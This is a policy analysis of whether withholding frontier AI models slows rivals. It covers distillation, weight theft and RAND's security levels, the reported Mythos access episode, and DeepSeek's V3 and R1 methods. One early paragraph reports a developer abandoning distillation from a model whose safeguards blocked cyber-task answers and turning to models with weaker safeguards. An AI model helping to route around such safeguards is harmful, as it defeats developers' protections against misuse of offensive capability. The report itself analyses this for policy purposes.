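Kratsios argued in April that developers who rely on distillation would be in trouble as detection improved, according to Axios. Z.AI's missed launch of GLM-5.5 in November is the first public sign of this. Details in The Business Times make the delay look less serious for the company. GLM-5.5 was to have about 3 trillion parameters. In the same week as the report, Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says it performs like models three or four times that size. If outside tests confirm this, the safeguards will have delayed GLM-5.5 by more than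 they delayed Z.AI in reaching that level of ability.

The April memorandum also claimed that models from unauthorised distillation don't match the original's full performance. Lebovic tested this on ten hacking scenarios that use unpublished flaws, including one in a major American bank's systems. Z.AI's GLM 5.1, allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6, as did Qwen 3.6 Plus. The students may have surpassed their teacher, as Lambert thinks possible, or the teacher may have contributed less than the accusers believe. Either way, the public teacher's ability did not limit the student's. The newer American models Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still beat GLM 5.1.

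Z.AI's later work on GLM-5.3 was a small test of what happens when one source closes. According to Anthropic, Z.AI tried to collect Fable's answers on cyber tasks before releasing the model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to two models whose safeguards they judged weaker, using another American company's leading model to produce the solutions and Opus 4.6 mostly to grade them. By October GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber measure.

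Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which it offers to the public. We would expect this if withholding a model protects it from distillation. But Chinese developers could still query Opus and its competitors throughout that time, so the lack of attempts doesn't show how far they would have fallen behind without access to those models.

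## Theft of model weights and unauthorised use of restricted models

A rival can steal a model's weights whether or not the owner has released the model. The rival immediately gets all of the model's abilities, including those customers have never seen, whereas distillation transfers only what a student model can learn from its answers. The rival can also train other models on the stolen model's outputs, including the reasoning and probabilities that an API hides, without a provider monitoring its use.

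Withholding a model protects against theft only by leaving fewer copies to steal, and it may not remove many. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, considers five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on the trained model, internal use, the public API, and copies that run on another organisation's premises. A developer that keeps a model entirely to itself removes only the last two. Sharing it with selected partners reduces the risk less, because the developer still has to keep the model online for them.

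### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights and estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. It then defined a security level (SL) for each class, with defences that would probably stop attackers of that class.

| Level | Attackers it would probably stop | Independent layers of defence |
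|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight |

RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5, the highest of its five security levels, was "currently not possible", and that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The experts it consulted largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some thought that SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought that no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

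RAND's estimates concern a single operation, and a state can try repeatedly. If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, then over n attempts:

**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since one good defence may defeat all of them, so this figure probably overstates the risk. Even so, a low success rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker with plenty of time and staff. RAND estimates that the leading state agencies can each carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, across all their targets.

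### The level developers have reached

Developers don't publish their security levels (SLs), so the assessments come from outsiders. In a May talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, while a few might have started on SL4 and some were well below the rest. Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants to make SL5 available to American developers by 2028, but thought they were not on course for it.

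*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a security newsletter article, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which should stop criminals and insiders but not states. Anthropic has similarly said that its ASL-3 security standard should protect against most attackers, but not against state programmes that specifically target the company.

Moving to a higher security level is slow because the measures interfere with the work. At SL5, RAND would keep weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for the copies that serve users. It says protecting those copies to the same standard needs further research. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a developer could run a model for users at all under SL5. She also argues that government security clearances take too long for the industry, that AI companies depend heavily on foreign staff, and that splitting information between teams,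 as secret programmes do, would reduce productivity too much.

Withholding a model has a possible security benefit that its advocates seldom mention. If nobody outside the company uses the model, the developer could keep it on an isolated network, which is very difficult with a commercial API. But isolation would also inconvenience the developer's own researchers, who are usually the people who most want to use the newest model. Keeping a model off the market while hundreds of employees query it from their ordinary computers would improve its security only a little.

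The standard of security that developers need may also be rising. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's report, calls for a national effort to reach SL5. Nevo expects AI models to strengthen less well-funded attackers. If so, defences that stopped criminal groups in 2024 may not stop them later.

### Known leaks and thefts

The clearest case is LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, somebody posted the weights publicly online. Meta could not withdraw access because it had given researchers the weights. RAND says that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, have leaked irreversibly. Its other example is a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. These cases show that weights shared with a limited group can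 quickly become public, but they provide little evidence of how well a developer's own servers would withstand a foreign intelligence service.

Other incidents involved information about AI rather than the models. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Thiergart cites the case of a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. Employees with legitimate access can evidently take large amounts of material even from a company known for strong security.

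Theft of know-how is harder to prevent than theft of weights. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so a developer can watch for a transfer of that size. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that an employee can pass on some methods in a brief conversation, and that an outsider may learn others by glimpsing a screen. Thiergart says a valuable method can be a couple of lines of code.

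Neither RAND in 2024 nor Thiergart in 2025 cited a confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. The American accusations of 2026 against Chinese developers concern copying models' answers, not stealing weights. The lack of confirmed cases proves little, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. RAND adds that most such intruders stay in a system for years before anyone finds them.

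The absence of a public case is weak evidence that no state has stolen a frontier model. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has already stolen one, and that any such theft would have had a 10% chance of becoming public by now. Without a public case, their estimate should fall only to about 18%. If the chance of exposure were 50%, the estimate would fall to 11%. These inputs are guesses, but the estimate falls a long way only if thefts usually come to light.

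Anthropic alleges that Chinese developers had millions of exchanges with Claude. A company that held Claude's weights would have had little need for these, so the accused developers probably didn't have the weights. An intelligence agency could still have a copy that it uses for espionage and doesn't share with them.

### The reported Chinese access to Mythos

Someone can also use a restricted model without permission and without obtaining its weights. When the US government issued its export order on 12 June, Anthropic had shared Mythos only with selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Albergotti (2026) reported the next day in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, published by the news site Semafor, that officials had acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed the model. The claim came from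 one unnamed person. Albergotti wrote that it was unclear which organisation this was, how it gained access and how the White House found out.

Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the order, and that the company prohibits use of its products from within China. Anthropic did not say in its reply whether anyone linked to China had used Mythos.

Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported two days later that, according to the White House, Anthropic had made Mythos available to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and officials had then threatened export controls. A source close to Anthropic said the entity was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without any such threat. WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* (2026) identified the company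 as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator and an investor in Anthropic.

These reports probably describe the same episode, although nobody has confirmed that SK Telecom was Semafor's "China-linked group". If it was, the description exaggerates the company's ties to China. WIRED found that SK Telecom earned only about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and had seven employees there. It sold its stake of about 6.6% in the state-owned operator China Unicom in 2009. It still has about $17 million invested in a joint venture that the two companies founded, and other firms in the SK conglomerate have large businesses in China. SK Telecom denies having any ties to the country.

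SK Telecom also had Anthropic's permission to use Mythos. Nobody has published evidence that the company passed the model's answers to anyone in China or let anyone there use its account. It joined the programme in June and lost access before the order of 12 June, so it could use the model for less than two weeks. Anthropic could end that access immediately because the weights had stayed on the provider's servers.

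Two weeks of covert use could still have helped an attacker find flaws in important software. The attacker's questions would look like the defensive work that partners were supposed to do, and the attacker could go on using the flaws after losing access to the model. Semafor raised the possibility of distillation, which means training another model on Mythos's answers. That needs a large number of answers, while finding flaws might take far fewer questions, and Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos.

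The episode also shows how partner programmes grow. According to Financial News (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, the administration approved 111 organisations for Mythos, and Anthropic later disclosed about 50 more. If each of 160 partners had a 0.5% chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the formula for repeated attempts gives a 55% chance that at least one would. AI Pulse's *US government suspects China-linked group accessed powerful AI model* (2026), a short digest of an article in The Verge, mentions that a group on Discord had access to Mythos for two weeks, but doesn't explain how the group got in.

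### What a thief still needs

RAND says that using stolen weights requires knowing the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, and having chips to run it. The architecture may be possible to infer from the weights. K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. One copy would need at least 22 chips with 128 gigabytes of memory each, plus some more chips for the working memory the model uses while answering. A large company or a government agency could manage this easily.

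Running the model heavily costs more, but still not much by the standards of frontier AI. RAND estimated the cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or less than $5 million per trillion. Chinese developers allegedly collected roughly 2 to 5 trillion tokens from Claude in 2026, and a thief could generate as many at that price for at most about $26 million. Today's largest models may cost more per token. Serving millions of customers would take many more chips, and Chinese developers are already short of them.

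Selling a stolen model could expose the theft, much as a label in Composer 2's output revealed that it was built on a Chinese model. A thief therefore has good reason to use the copy privately, for hacking, research or training other models. The theft might then show up in published benchmark scores only as unusually fast improvement in the thief's own models.

Building a successor is harder. RAND describes the weights as the end product of compute, training data and improved methods, and a thief who takes the weights gets none of these. The thief can continue training the stolen model, which saves the months and money of pre-training, but still needs practice tasks and software for reinforcement learning, and researchers who know what to change. Training a larger model from scratch would require everything the original developer needed.

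Stolen methods can keep their value longer than stolen weights, because a developer can use them again in its next model. If compute growth and better methods together make a rival ten times more effective each year, then by the earlier formula for months gained, a method that halved the compute needed for a given ability would bring the rival forward by 3.6 months. It would keep helping with later models until the rival would have found the method independently or the field moved on to a better one.

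### How long a stolen model stays useful

A stolen model is worth most while it is better than anything the thief could otherwise have. Its useful life is roughly:

**useful life = months the rival would need to match the model − model's age when stolen − months to get it running**

The table assumes the thief takes one month to get the model running. Its rows use the recent lag of about six months and scaling01's central and upper forecasts of 11 and 14 months for matching Mythos Preview.

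| Months the rival would need to match the model | Useful life if stolen when new | If stolen after 3 months | If stolen after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 months | 2 months | None |
| 11 | 10 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| 14 | 13 months | 10 months | 7 months |

If a developer uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, a thief who steals it on release day gets two months less useful life from it than one who steals it at completion. Withholding a model for longer gives thieves more time to steal it while it is still ahead of everything on the market.

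The gain from stealing a model also shrinks as the leader improves. At the recent pace of American records on the Epoch index, a stolen leading model that the rival did not improve would trail by about 3.5 points after three months and 7 after six. After a little over four months, it would be as far behind as K3 was at its launch.

LLaMA's leaked weights lost their special value about as quickly. Meta released the model's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download in July 2023, less than five months after the leak.

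This arithmetic assumes one theft. An undetected intruder could copy each new model as the developer finishes it, which would reduce the rival's lag to the time it takes to move the files and set them up. RAND notes that state intruders often go unnoticed for years, so this risk is more than theoretical. Removing the intruder would end the supply, but the rival would keep its latest copy.

A stolen model could also be more valuable if it speeds up the thief's own research, since that benefit would continue after the model was no longer ahead. Thiergart argues that once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, a gap of days or weeks could become decisive. In her talk she applies this argument mainly to sabotage, but a stolen model would also shorten the gap. It is uncertain how much it would help a developer with few chips, who would have to divide them between running the model and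 running the experiments it proposes.

### How the risk of theft changes the value of withholding

Commey's model can show how much the ease of theft matters. With the earlier example's averages of 6 months for distillation and 12 for independent research, changing only the time for theft gives these results:

| Average time for a theft to succeed | Rival's average arrival if the model is released | If the model is withheld | Delay from withholding |
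|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.4 months | 4.0 months | 1.6 months |
| 24 months | 3.4 months | 8.0 months | 4.6 months |
| 48 months | 3.7 months | 9.6 months | 5.9 months |
| Theft impossible | 4.0 months | 12.0 months | 8.0 months |

The same restriction delays a rival five times as long when theft is impossible as when theft takes six months on average. A developer with weak security can therefore lose most of the benefit of withholding a model, even though its customers still cannot use it.

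Withholding could also slow theft if the developer moved the model to an isolated network. Suppose this doubled the average time for a theft from 24 months to 48. The rival would then catch up after 9.6 months instead of 3.4, a delay of 6.2 months, 1.6 of them due to better security. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes a rival has fully caught up once it steals the model. That is right for a state that wants to use the model for hacking, but it overstates how much theft helps a rival build the next one.

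## Catching up through independent research and published ideas

A rival that can neither query a model nor steal its weights can still draw on its own researchers, the scientific literature and whatever the model's owner has revealed. Withholding the model can delay the rival only for as long as it needs to catch up by these means.

### How long outsiders took to match closed models

The table lists four models whose owners kept the weights or the method private, and shows how soon someone else had a comparable model.

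| Closed model | Comparable model elsewhere | Months | What outsiders had to work from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Copies by more than five groups, by August 2019 | 6 or fewer | The paper and the weights of smaller versions |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | DeepMind's Gopher, December 2020 | 7 | The paper |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 | The paper, answers through an API and free training software |
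| AlphaFold 2, December 2020 | RoseTTAFold, July 2021 | 7 | Contest scores and an outline of the design |
| o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 | Scores, final answers and a general description of the training |

OpenAI feared that people would misuse GPT-2, so it released the model in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million weights in February 2019 to the full 1.5 billion in November. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version five times as large. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe how two master's students with no language model experience reproduced the full version using about $50,000 of cloud computing donated by Google. The students adapted the code of a similar model called Grover. OpenAI had published few details of its training data and didn't answer their questions,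 so they rebuilt the dataset by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Their copy predicted text about as well as the original on most datasets.

Withholding GPT-2 restricted the public more than it restricted other laboratories. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the episode, notes that Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI also withheld models. OpenAI acknowledged that others had published larger models by the time of GPT-2's final release. Some researchers told MIT Technology Review that replications of GPT-2 had made the withholding moot.

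GPT-3 had over 100 times as many weights as GPT-2, and fewer groups could afford to copy it. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier, estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts. DeepMind already had the chips and the engineers, and produced a better model in seven months. Meta, the first to deliberately copy GPT-3, took 23 months. Tsinghua University and the Chinese developer now called Z.AI had a model that was probably better than GPT-3 after 27 months.

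AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the closest case to a pure test of independent research, because outsiders could not use it until July 2021. DeepMind had shown its results at a contest seven months earlier but described the design only in outline. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* reports how a university team, working "in the absence of a published method", tried many ways of passing information between the parts of a network. Their first design did considerably better than the contest's second-best method, and they then added a track for positions in three dimensions. According to Epoch AI, the resulting program, RoseTTAFold, reached 80.3% accuracy with about half the training compute of AlphaFold 2, which reached 90.2%.

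The o1 case is the only one in the table where the follower was a Chinese developer. DeepSeek's R1 matched the December 2024 version of o1 in school competition mathematics (79.8% against 79.2%) and nearly matched it in programming contests. It trailed on graduate-level science (71.5% against 75.7%) and further behind on short factual questions (30% against 47%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1's API was hard to reach from mainland China.

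The four-month figure could overstate or understate the lag. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model shows that the company was already training V3 on answers from an R1-series model by December 2024, so it had a working version within about three months of o1's announcement. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the true lag longer.

These cases probably make catching up look faster than it usually is, since they became well known partly because the followers succeeded. Catching up with GPT-4 took longer. OpenAI published almost nothing about the model's design when it released it in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it on Epoch AI's index until May 2024.

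### What an announcement reveals

When OpenAI announced o1, it said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length, and that scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI kept the algorithm, the training problems and the model's full reasoning secret.

DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's training algorithm, because its researchers had published their own in February 2024, seven months before o1 was released. OpenAI's o1 showed that this kind of training kept improving results at a large scale, and what scores a successful system could reach. DeepSeek still had to work out which problems to use, how to reward the answers and whether the model needed example solutions. Answers from OpenAI's models could have helped with some of this, though DeepSeek denies copying o1's reasoning.

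GPT-3 provides the best evidence that showing what a model can do helps others catch up. Rethink Priorities concludes that DeepMind and Google had everything they needed to build a similar model except the insight that it would be so useful. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up its imitators more than donated compute or free software did. Rethink Priorities also estimates that if OpenAI had not published its work, it would have taken about six months (90% interval of 1 to 18 months) for anyone else to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it.

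This is one of the few direct estimates of how long secrecy can delay competitors. It applies to complete secrecy in 2020, when few companies were trying to build very large language models. Secrecy probably delays competitors less now that many companies are pursuing the same ideas. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's method within two weeks of the model's announcement.

OpenAI and DeepMind also delayed publication, by an estimated four months for GPT-3 and nine for Gopher. Rethink Priorities thinks both delays slowed imitators significantly but doesn't say by how much. Secrecy can also hide a follower's progress. DeepMind surpassed GPT-3 in December 2020 but did not say so until a year later.

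### How DeepSeek reduced the cost of V3

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it released in December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the final training run at 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips and finished pre-training in under two months. The $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments.

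A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, 61 in V3's case. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every weight helps to process every token. V3 uses a sparse mixture of experts instead. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, of which the model chooses eight for each token, plus one that always runs. To choose, it compares a list of numbers representing the token, u, with a list belonging to each expert, eᵢ:

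**scoreᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ)**

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and the sigmoid function converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The model runs the eight experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs in proportion to the scores. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights, or 5.5%, for any one token.

A standard approximation shows what this does to the compute needed for pre-training:

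**compute ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens**

For V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Using all 671 billion weights on every token would have taken 18 times as many. The true saving is smaller, because a sparse model is less capable than a dense model with the same total number of weights. Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion weights, is a fairer comparison. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat it on most benchmarks while using one-eleventh as many weights per token.

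Sparse models waste chips if most tokens go to a few experts, because the hardware holding the others sits idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse at its main task. DeepSeek adds a small adjustment to each expert's score when choosing among them. After each training step, it lowers the adjustment for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few.

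DeepSeek also reduced the memory that V3 needs while generating text. For each new token, a model looks back at the earlier ones, and to avoid repeating work it stores two lists of numbers for each of them, called keys and values. V3 has 128 parallel "heads" that each use 128 numbers per list, so ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 instead stores a compressed list of 512 numbers, from which it can rebuild the keys and values, and 64 more that carry the token's position. The total is 576 numbers, about 57 times fewer.

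For a text of 128,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, compression cuts the memory needed from about 510 gigabytes to 9. Few designers would choose such large heads without compression, so it is fairer to compare the model with a conventional one of the same width, which would need about 25 times as much memory. Compression makes a model cheaper to run, which also helps in reinforcement learning, where the model has to write millions of long answers.

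Even with these methods, DeepSeek remained subject to the usual relationship between scale and cost. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied a common rule, 20 training tokens per weight, to V3's 671 billion weights. The result, 13.4 trillion tokens, is close to the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used. The match depends on counting all the weights, because the rule gives only 0.7 trillion tokens for the active ones. But the reported running costs also fit a dense model of roughly 38 billion weights.

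### How R1 learned from checkable answers

DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model by training it on problems whose answers a computer can check. *DeepSeek-R1* lists about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming tasks, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. A program compared the model's final answer with the correct one, or ran its code on test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. The model got credit only for correct answers in the required format, however it reasoned.

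The training method, called Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, uses the advantage described earlier, A, which compares an answer's reward with its group's average. It changes the weights to raise the average of the following quantity over the group:

**value of an answer = min(r × A, clip(r) × A) − β × drift**

The ratio r is the probability of the answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. An r of 1.2 means the update made the answer 20% more likely. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which limits how much one group of answers can change the model. The drift term is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a saved copy of itself, and β sets its strength.

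Suppose a model has two ways of solving an equation. In 20% of its attempts it checks its work and is always right, and in the other 80% it guesses and is always wrong. In a group of five answers, one is correct, so the average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The table shows the effect of an update that raises the share of checked answers from 20% to 24%.

| | The correct answer | Each of the four wrong answers |
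|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage, A | (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = +2 | (0 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −0.5 |
| Probability of this method before the update | 20% | 80% |
| Probability after the update | 24% | 76% |
| r | 1.2 | 0.95 |
| r × A | 2.4 | −0.475 |

Before the update, r is 1 for every answer, and the group's average is (2 − 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0. After the update, the average is (2.4 − 4 × 0.475) / 5 = 0.1, so training favours the change. The next groups will contain more checked answers, and the process repeats. With ε at 0.2, a common setting for such methods, the correct answer would add nothing more to the average once its probability passed 24%. DeepSeek set ε at 10 for R1 because a tight limit would have stopped the model from learning from many tokens, although a loose limit can make training unstable. It set β at only 0.001 and replaced the saved copy every 400 steps.

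In this example, the habit of checking spreads because checked answers are right more often. Something similar happened to R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek trained without example solutions. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Its accuracy on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark rose from about 55% to 90%. Its answers also mixed Chinese and English and were hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek therefore started with a few thousand readable examples and alternated between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.

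GRPO's advantage over the older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), is mainly that it needs fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward, while GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In DeepSeek's comparison on a small model, a carefully tuned PPO nearly matched GRPO.

Training R1 from V3 took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what V3 had taken. This helps explain why DeepSeek could follow o1 so quickly, since it already had a strong base model and the new step took little compute. Ideas that require a much larger model spread more slowly, as happened with GPT-3.

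### Measuring algorithmic progress

V3 and R1 are examples of algorithmic progress, which means reaching the same ability with less compute. Researchers measure it by comparing how much compute developers needed to reach a given ability at two different dates.

Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. In March 2022, DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. By its formulas, a model with about 15 billion weights trained on 1.2 trillion tokens would match GPT-3 with 1.05 × 10²³ operations. That is a threefold reduction in 22 months, or a factor of about 1.8 a year.

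Falling training costs are a poor substitute for this measurement. The final training run for Meta's copy of GPT-3 cost about $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for the original, but Meta's newer chips were up to six times as efficient. Almost all of the sevenfold saving may therefore have come from hardware.

Estimates also depend on which models the researchers compare. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and speculatively guesses 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Those figures would mean a tenfold reduction in compute in four months. But nobody outside OpenAI knows o1's true figure, and a leader exploring a new method has little reason to use the minimum amount of compute.

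Developers have also been adding compute. Training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 1,600 times as many as GPT-3 five years earlier. That is growth by a factor of 4.2 a year, and multiplying it by the 1.8 from better methods gives about 8. The 1.8 reflects a single improvement and leaves out all progress in reinforcement learning, so a combined factor of around 10 a year is a reasonable round number.

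### How ideas travel in both directions

Papers are the most visible channel through which ideas pass between countries, as the main methods in DeepSeek's V3 model show. Google researchers had published a large mixture-of-experts model years earlier, and DeepSeek made the experts smaller and more numerous. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict two tokens ahead, adapting an idea from a 2024 paper by researchers at Meta. It then published its own version of each method in enough detail for others to use, and advised chip makers on how to design hardware for these methods.

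American developers can use all of this. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, credits Chinese developers with advances in design and training that have become industry standards. Luong notes that DeepSeek made the mixture of experts, an existing design, popular in large open models, and the leading models now commonly use it. Epoch AI makes the same point about research in general. Leaders can copy followers too, especially those that publish their weights.

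Software and data also spread ideas. The developers who imitated GPT-3 relied on free programs for splitting a large model across thousands of chips. Rethink Priorities uses the term "diffusion cascade" for the way the spread of tools, datasets and smaller models makes a closed model easier to reproduce. A developer that keeps its best model private but publishes the software used to train it still helps its rivals.

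Researchers know details that papers leave out. The R1 paper credits one researcher, Junxiao Song, with proposing GRPO and others with refining it, so a competitor could learn a lot by hiring one person. The paper also marks at least four contributors as having left the team. Researchers move from rich companies to poorer ones, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but they also move the other way.

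Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. This reduces the number who take American methods home, though researchers can also share methods by talking to former colleagues.

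Economists have measured how much companies gain from one another's research, though not specifically in AI. Epoch AI cites a study that found a 10% rise in research spending by firms working on similar technology raised a company's market value by 2 to 3%. Epoch AI doubts that effects of this size could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

### Why compute slows the rival

Chinese developers have much less compute than their American rivals. Luong cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made at least $350 billion of capital investments in AI in 2025, while China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion. Bank of America's estimate for China, however, was $98 billion. For 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence forecast more than $400 billion for the four American companies and no growth in China. Training Grok 4 took about 33 times as much compute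 as training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the largest Chinese run that Luong lists for 2025.

Epoch AI argues that better ideas can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Most of a developer's compute goes on experiments, so a company with less of it can test fewer ideas and has more trouble finding out which ones still work at a large scale. Some inventions, including the Transformer design behind today's language models, also save more compute in larger training runs, which favours companies that can afford those runs.

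Developers still need to run experiments even when they know a method works. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI's total spending on GPT-3 was about 4.1 times the cost of the final training run. For Meta, which had OpenAI's paper to work from, the estimated ratio was still 3.5. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Z.AI spend much more on experiments than on final training.

The earlier formula for the months gained by distillation can also estimate the delay due to a shortage of compute, if nothing else separates the two sides. The leader's compute divided by the rival's, d, takes the place of the saving, and g is again the rival's yearly growth from chips and better methods together:

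**months to catch up = 12 × log d / log g**

| Leader's advantage in compute | g = 5 | g = 10 | g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 33 times | 26 months | 18 months | 12 months |

The value of g for China is uncertain. If Chinese investment stays flat, China's compute will probably grow more slowly than America's, and g could be nearer 5 than 10. Smuggled chips and foreign data centres would raise g.

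The formula gives a rough estimate of the combined effect of all forms of help. With a tenfold disadvantage and a g of 10, Chinese developers should trail by 12 months, but recent measurements put them about six months behind. Distillation, borrowed ideas, their own inventions or hidden chips could explain the six-month difference, as could American companies spending more of their compute on products that don't raise test scores. If distillation explained all of it, ending every form of distillation would add about six months to the lag. The same reasoning gives only two months with a g of 30, and 11 months with a g of 5.

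These figures are closer to an upper limit than a best guess, since distillation is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Withholding a single model would add even less. But the limit could be too low if Chinese developers have other handicaps that distillation helps them overcome, such as the shortage of good training data that Kevin Xu describes in Interconnected. A Chinese team that tried local suppliers found their data too poor to use.

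Compute may also become a more serious constraint. Epoch AI expects American developers to have data centres with millions of chips soon, and thinks export controls and weak domestic chip production make China unlikely to narrow the gap much in the next two or three years. It quotes Tang Jie, a founder of Z.AI, as saying that the AI gap between the two countries may be "actually widening". Developers with more chips can also run more AI systems to speed up their own research. Epoch AI is much less certain about the longer term, because China could learn to make better chips in large numbers.

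### Whether scarcity has made Chinese developers more inventive

Luong argues that Chinese developers invent partly out of necessity, because a shortage of compute drives them to look for alternatives to making models bigger. Epoch AI accepts part of this argument. A developer with few chips has more reason to risk an unusual method that could save compute, while a company planning an enormous training run may prefer a proven method because it would lose more if the run failed.

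DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip made for China to comply with American export rules, with slower connections between chips. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, a type that sends a lot of data between chips, and without special measures it would have spent about as much time communicating as computing. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that the chips could compute and communicate at the same time, and limited each token to experts on at most four servers. They also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic. A company with unrestricted chips would have had less reason to do this.

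But such examples show only that scarcity influences what Chinese developers invent, not that it makes them invent more. Engineers with faster chips might have spent the same months on something else. According to Epoch AI, many of the most important advances came from companies with plenty of compute, including the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models, which came from Google and OpenAI. Secrecy also distorts comparisons between Chinese and American developers, because the Chinese ones publish many of their methods while the leading American ones now keep most of theirs private. American companies may have found similar ways to save compute without publishing them.

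A shortage of chips also limits developers in ways that aren't obvious from their successful models. DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because testing each attempt took too long, and R1 was hardly better than V3 at those tasks. Efficient methods don't give DeepSeek a lasting advantage either, because once it publishes them, a company with ten times the chips can use them too and keep its lead in computing power.

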